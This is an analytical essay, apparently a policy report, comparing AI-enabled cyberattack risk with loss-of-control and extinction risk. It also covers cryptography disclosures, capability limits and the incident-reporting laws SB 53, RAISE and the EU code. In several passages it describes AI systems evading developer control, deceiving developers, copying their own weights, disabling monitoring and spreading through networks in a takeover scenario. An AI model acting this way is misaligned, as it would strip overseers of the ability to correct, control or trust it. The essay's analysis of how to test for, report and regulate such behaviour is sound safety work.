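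Dubber and Lazar find the usual accounts of lost control vague, and offer their scenario, which doesn't require superintelligence, as a more concrete alternative. They also define catastrophe much more broadly than extinction. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which is at the lower end of their scale, killed more than 200,000 people, or less than 0.01% of humanity. Preventing that many deaths is still a good reason for safety work.

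To cause extinction, a cyberattack would have to set off something worse, such as a nuclear war. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's AI can make other existential risks worse. On this view, the chance that a cyberattack leads to extinction depends mostly on how people respond to it. For example, a blackout that is only a costly nuisance when two governments recognise it as an accident could be far more dangerous during a military crisis.

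The median forecast among experts in the June survey was a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The experts most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Their median forecast for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity was 2%.

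### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most extinction scenarios involve one overwhelming event. Kasirzadeh calls this kind of risk decisive and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Existential risk here includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. Climate change is comparable, because each emission does little damage but the total damage can be irreversible.

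Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. By then, AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has destroyed many jobs, surveillance has eroded trust in governments, and insecure household devices have given attackers more and more power. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments are too divided to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

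The damage a cyberattack does depends on the condition of the society it hits, and in this scenario it does far more than it would in a healthy society. This partly answers the point that even very damaging attacks fall far short of extinction. The scenario also gives people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction a reason to work on some of the same problems.

One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or failing to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and gives Covid-19 as an example of a local crisis that soon disrupted economies everywhere. Covid-19 shows that shocks can spread quickly, but it is poor evidence that the damage from a global shock would be permanent, because most economies recovered within a few years.

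Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, and replies that the complexity is realistic and a reason to build better monitoring. This is sensible advice, but the hypothesis remains hard to test because Kasirzadeh does not say where the critical thresholds lie. Without them, we can't tell whether a society that has survived a dozen shocks is resilient or close to collapse. The accumulative view has more evidence than the decisive view for its early steps, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, but about as little evidence as the decisive view for its final step.

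Kapoor and Narayanan share Kasirzadeh's interest in gradual harm but object that the account still depends largely on attackers. They worry more about inequality and other harms that ordinary business can cause without a cyberattack.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

A common reason for basing the case for safety work on cyberattacks is that talk of extinction draws attention away from them. A House of Lords committee warned policymakers not to let exaggerated fears of extinction distract them from nearer problems, including cyberattacks, though it accepted that catastrophe can't be ruled out. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes the committee's position and criticises the focus on extinction for neglecting people in poorer countries.

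Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract the public from immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

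One group of participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. For consistency, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

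The extinction headlines made people more inclined to think AI capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. Every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

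One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which the extinction headlines lowered people's ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found no such effect, so the drop may well have been due to chance.

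These experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which reading about one danger makes people care less about another. They are weaker evidence about governments, which have to divide limited budgets between dangers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the findings leave open how such stories affect funding, expertise and regulation. The results also may not carry over to cyberattacks, because the public concerns that Hoes and Gilardi highlight are bias, misinformation and job losses.

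Evidence that concern about extinction has distracted institutions is hard to get because several things changed at once. In one version of the argument, talk of existential risk led to hype and investment in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* suggests a simpler explanation: ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. To settle the matter, researchers would have to find out whether governments that took up extinction risk then spent less on cybersecurity than similar governments that didn't.

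### Does a case based on cyber risk undervalue safety work?

If extinction is a real possibility, a case based only on cyberattacks leaves out most of what safety work could achieve. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that low probability alone doesn't make a risk a low priority, because the value of reducing the risk depends on its probability multiplied by its impact.

As a rough calculation, suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion a year and reduces every kind of harm from AI by 1%. The experts expect reported cybercrime losses in 2031 to be $24 billion higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. The programme would therefore prevent about $240 million a year in cybercrime losses, which is too little to justify its cost without other benefits.

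The same experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2%. If it killed 800 million people, the expected number of deaths would be 16 million, or about 670,000 a year. The Forecasting Research Institute treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion of damage in its AI forecasts, which makes the expected harm about $1.5 trillion a year. Reducing that harm by 1% would be worth about $15 billion a year, 15 times the programme's cost. Even if the chance of catastrophe were 0.1%, the programme would roughly break even.

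So someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely but possible would badly undervalue the programme by counting only cyberattacks. But the 1% reduction in risk is an invented figure, and such a figure is much harder to check for catastrophe than for cybercrime. Researchers can compare how many intrusions succeed with and without a safeguard, but they can't count the takeovers it prevented. If the programme reduced the risk of catastrophe by only 0.01%, that benefit would fall to about $150 million a year, and the programme would no longer be worth its cost.

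The usual reply is that the cyber case depends on fewer contested premises, because it doesn't require superintelligence, systems with hostile aims or a failure to switch them off. This makes it easier to persuade a sceptical government, and makes the case less vulnerable to errors in long-range forecasts.

The evidence on cyberattacks isn't a reason to ignore extinction when deciding how much to spend. If either risk would be enough to justify a programme, the programme is at least as likely to be justified when both are considered as when only one is. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point against a *Nature* editorial that dismissed existential risk as hypothetical, and asks why people shouldn't care about short-term risks, long-term risks and the connections between them.

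The argument from cyberattacks is best used to set a minimum estimate of what safety work is worth. That minimum is fairly high for testing models' hacking ability and monitoring agents, which would be useful even if nobody ever built a superintelligence, but much lower for research on finding hidden aims in a model, which does little to stop criminals. If Christiano is even partly right, a government that funded only what cyber risk justified would probably spend too little on that research.

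## How the policy responses compare

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable their models become, so that people stay in control of them. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had each found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. The limits would matter most if AI became far more capable than people, but the cryptography needs replacing even if that never happens.

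### A weakness that no patch can remove

Public-key cryptography lets two computers set up a secure connection without sharing a secret beforehand. It relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve, such as finding the two large prime numbers that were multiplied to produce a given number. A company can patch a programming mistake in its own product, but a weakness in the underlying mathematics affects every product that uses the algorithm, and the algorithm then has to be replaced everywhere.

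A large enough quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems that today's public-key cryptography relies on, so the US standards agency NIST has published "post-quantum" standards that use different mathematics. Governments and companies had planned to switch over several years. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order earlier in the year moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, and that Google had set a target of 2029.

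Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, according to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They told the US government first and consulted it on what to publish and when. They did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They say the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. Even so, both companies now plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

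That hurry makes sense because attackers can store encrypted data now and read it later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. If data must stay secret for $x$ years, its owner needs $y$ years to switch to new cryptography, and attackers need $z$ years to break the old kind, some of the data will be exposed whenever

$$x + y > z.$$

Suppose a hospital has to keep records confidential for 20 years and needs three years to replace its current cryptography. A successful attack on that cryptography at any time in the next 23 years would expose some records that should still be secret. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in a 2 December advisory, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

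### What the companies held back

Anthropic had been much more open about earlier findings. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and to attack a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing them helped designers without giving criminals anything to exploit. But replacing an algorithm already in use takes years, and a published attack on it would be useful to criminals for most of that time.

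But people who don't know which algorithm is weak can't tell which systems to change first. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told everyone to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of public-key cryptography. A large part of the internet uses them.

Secrecy also caused confusion about the remedy. On 30 November Anthropic had published separate research on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, and said it was "somewhat less confident" in two of those standards over the long run. Otto's article linked the NSA's warning to this research, so a reader could have concluded that the post-quantum replacements were what had failed. The companies said in their joint statement three days later that the two matters were unrelated.

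By then, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) write in *The world is not ending*, a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they advised businesses to move quickly. A prominent statement on 2 December that the lattice research was a separate matter would have prevented some of this confusion without helping an attacker.

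The lattice research isn't a good reason to delay the switch. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who shared the 2012 Turing Award, notes that the new attack would need a quantum computer of astronomical size and doesn't improve on known attacks that use ordinary computers. The research does support building systems whose owners can swap algorithms without replacing the whole product, since the new standards may one day need replacing too.

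### The pause and Goldwasser's objection

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had already been telling officials since the summer that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The companies hadn't broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

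VandeHei couldn't tell whether all of them had agreed, but Reuters' sources said the same day that they had. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, which carries the Reuters report, Anthropic stopped in October and Google in November. The NSA is also considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography, limits on what commercial users can do with AI in this area, and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions.

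*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. People trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so less research means less reason for trust. And no one can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has a commercial interest in more cryptography, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

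In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser's argument with approval and don't mention a pause. If Reuters' sources are right, both companies had already accepted a request to pause, though they may have disagreed with it.

Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports Goldwasser's view. If they found the same ones, a third developer with a similar model would probably find them too. If they found different ones, there are probably more to find. Either way, a pause at three American companies is unlikely to keep such discoveries from others for long.

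The security expert Christopher Soghoian makes the same point about the NSA's proposals, because foreign AI companies could continue the research. *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters report, includes his comments and an estimate that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate for open-weight models was four to seven months. By either estimate, a pause could protect the systems that organisations switch first, but it couldn't last until the federal deadline in 2030. However, these estimates are for general or hacking ability, and the gap in code-breaking could be larger.

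A better argument for a narrow pause, covering only the old algorithms, is that it would do defenders little harm. They already know that they should replace those algorithms. Finding a further weakness in one would not change that advice, and would create another secret that somebody could steal. The work defenders need most is research on the post-quantum standards, so that they learn whether the replacements are safe while they can still choose others. A pause on all AI-assisted cryptography would stop that research.

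### Britain's advice for December 2026

Most organisations cannot control whether a mathematical discovery stays secret, but they can follow the advice that Britain's NCSC published on 1 December, after GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* summarises the advice as a warning that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date. The agency recommends existing measures but wants organisations to carry them out faster.

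KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* highlights two recommendations, that organisations should connect fewer of their systems to the internet and that they should install urgent updates within hours. Verizon's median patching time is 43 days, so few organisations could meet that standard for everything they own. Disconnecting systems makes it more achievable. If a company has 300 machines reachable from the internet and only 30 need to be, it can disconnect the other 270 once and then concentrate on patching the 30 quickly.

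The agency was calmer than the NSA about cryptography. Its head, Richard Horne, wanted organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up their switch to post-quantum standards, but recommended a "measured approach" for most users, who also need to improve their general security. That seems right for a small business, because criminals already break in through unpatched software, and nobody has publicly shown that an attacker is using the new mathematical weaknesses.

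Nearly all of this is ordinary computer security, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AI mostly makes old remedies more urgent. The AI-specific part was the test that prompted the advice. In November the agency had already called for urgent investment in resilience, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The August open letter about a "limited window" had said organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

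### A limit based on predicting text

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, addressed a different danger in their proposal of 30 November. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were good enough, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

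To enforce a limit, developers need a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has $n$ tokens and the model gave the $i$-th token a probability of $p_i$ before seeing it, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. A model that gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 over the two tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum allowed perplexity.

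The measure takes little compute to calculate, and unlike AISI's hacking tests, it stays informative when a model solves every task. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. He also gave Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate.

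Extra training made Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro far better at writing exploits without a new underlying model. Such training can make a model much better at a task without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a developer at the perplexity limit could keep improving its models' hacking ability without breaking the agreement.

A limit based on capability tests would catch more of this, but it would bring back the problem of tests that models finish or recognise. Developers could agree to use both measures, with a model reaching the limit if it crosses the threshold on either.

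Even a well-measured limit would do little about cyberattacks in the near future. It would apply to superhuman abilities, but existing models can already take over a hardened simulated network. Attackers also use ready-made software with cheap open models, and a limit on the next generation of models would not affect those tools.

The proposal to limit general capability has the same weakness as the pause in cryptography, because developers outside the agreement could continue. It is also harder to end. The pause is no longer needed once organisations have replaced the old cryptography, but a limit on general capability has to last until developers can show that they can control more capable systems, and nobody knows when that will be.

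### A lawsuit to halt development

The American consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits want a court to go further and halt development of the most advanced models. On 12 November they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger AI poses to humanity.

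Those statements are good evidence that the companies know of a risk, but weaker evidence that developing the models is an unfair business practice, since a company can sincerely warn of a danger and argue that others would be more careless in its place. California's attorney general uses the same branch of law against OpenAI but points to break-ins that have already happened, which a court can examine without forecasting.

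For someone who thinks a takeover is likely within a few years, a halt is the most direct remedy. Its effect on cyberattacks is much less clear. The five companies would stop producing better hacking models, but existing models would remain in use. A Californian court can't stop open-weight developers in China, who would probably catch up within months. Defenders would then lose the lead that lets them find flaws before most attackers can. If attackers have the near-term advantage even with equal tools, as the National Academies consultation suggests, losing that lead could leave hospitals and water companies worse off for a time.

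A halt would be more useful for cybersecurity if it also covered Chinese developers and gave organisations time to patch. That would take an international agreement, which a lawsuit can't produce.

### Where the law covers both

Lawmakers have mostly avoided choosing between cyberattacks and loss of control. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all cover some cases of both, and none of them depends on a belief that extinction is possible.

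| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Voluntary way to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act |
| Size of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Same | No fixed number |
| Cyberattacks covered | Those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight | Same | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks that a model enables, including by helping people |
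| Loss of control covered | A model evading the control of its developer or user | Same | People losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

New York's legislature first passed a version of its bill with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Amendments then aligned the bill's definitions with California's.

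Each set of rules applies the same main duties to cyberattacks and loss of control. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, what they do about it and how they protect their models' weights. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report serious incidents. The EU code has a similar process for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must analyse each risk, decide whether it is acceptable and reduce it if it isn't.

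The definitions are less even-handed than the duties. California's SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. This excludes AI-assisted attacks directed by criminals, even ones as damaging as NotPetya. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people chose the targets and approved the main steps, so a far more destructive version might not count. SB 53 therefore treats cyberattacks almost as a form of loss of control. The EU code includes models that make it easier for people to attack, so it covers more of what concerns a sceptic who worries mainly about criminals.

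Another gap is that SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. The law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the intrusion caused neither. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that July's events did not meet those conditions. The EU code gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where a model copies its own weights to an outside computer. Lawyers could still dispute whether European duties apply to a prototype that OpenAI never planned to sell.

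A lower threshold would produce more useful reports. Fifty deaths is a reasonable definition of a catastrophe, but regulators who want to prevent one need to hear about the smaller failures that come before it. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for this reason.

Neither state law clearly required Anthropic or OpenAI to report the weaknesses in cryptography, since finding a flaw during a test is not an incident under either law. The companies told the government voluntarily, and officials responded with private requests. According to VandeHei, the NSA also examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. These actions resemble the June suspension of Fable 5, when officials acted quickly but without a settled procedure.

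Penalties differ too. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $3 million for repeat violations. The EU can fine a company that breaks the underlying duties up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million.

### Which measures serve which risk

The table sorts the main measures by the risk they reduce. Some measures in the first two groups also slightly reduce the other risk, but not by enough to be a good reason for adopting them.

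| Measure | Risk it mainly serves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Patching and disconnecting systems | Cyberattack | Removes the openings that most intruders use, but a system far more capable than people could find others |
| New cryptography | Cyberattack | Keeps data secret from people who can break the old algorithms, without changing any AI system's aims |
| Account bans and staged release | Cyberattack | Restrict what users can do, but a model can escape control before it has any users |
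| Limits on general capability | Extinction | Keep developers from building systems they can't control, but leave today's hacking tools in use |
| A halt to frontier development | Extinction | Stops the most capable systems from improving, at the cost of better tools for defenders |
| Testing before release | Both | A model that can take over a network could do so for a criminal or on its own |
| Incident reports | Both | Show how attackers misuse models and how often agents escape their limits |
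| Securing model weights | Both | Keeps criminals from running a model without safeguards, and rivals from using a stolen one to speed up a race |

Patching is the hardest response to classify. In Christiano's account of a takeover, AI agents spread through systems connected to the internet, and better security would slow them down. But it would help more against agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face than against a superintelligence. Someone worried mainly about extinction should welcome faster patching but would probably spend additional money on something else.

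Capability limits would move to the last group if they applied specifically to hacking. Requiring strong safeguards before developers release any model that can take over a well-defended network would reduce both risks. Unlike a limit on perplexity, this requirement would be based on a direct measure of an ability that criminals want and an escaped system would need.

Even measures that address both risks can differ in detail depending on the risk. To learn what criminals could do with a model, testers should give it good attack software and a person to help it. To learn whether people could lose control of the model, they should check whether it hides its aims, disables monitoring or tries to copy itself. One laboratory can run both sets of tests on the same model, but a government that pays only for the first set will learn little about loss of control.

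How much protection model weights need also depends on the threat. Protection that stops a criminal gang may not stop a state's best hackers, or an agent inside the company with legitimate access to its computers. A developer worried only about gangs could reasonably choose cheaper protection, especially if an open model with similar abilities will be available in six months. More expensive protection is easier to justify if the developer thinks a stolen model could start a race that nobody controls.

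Incident reports differ less between attacks by a thief and attacks by an agent acting alone. In both cases, the same form can record what the model did, who, if anyone, directed it, what harm followed and which safeguard failed. Developers often won't know the cause when the report is due. For example, when Hugging Face announced in July that its systems had been breached, it couldn't say whether a criminal was responsible.
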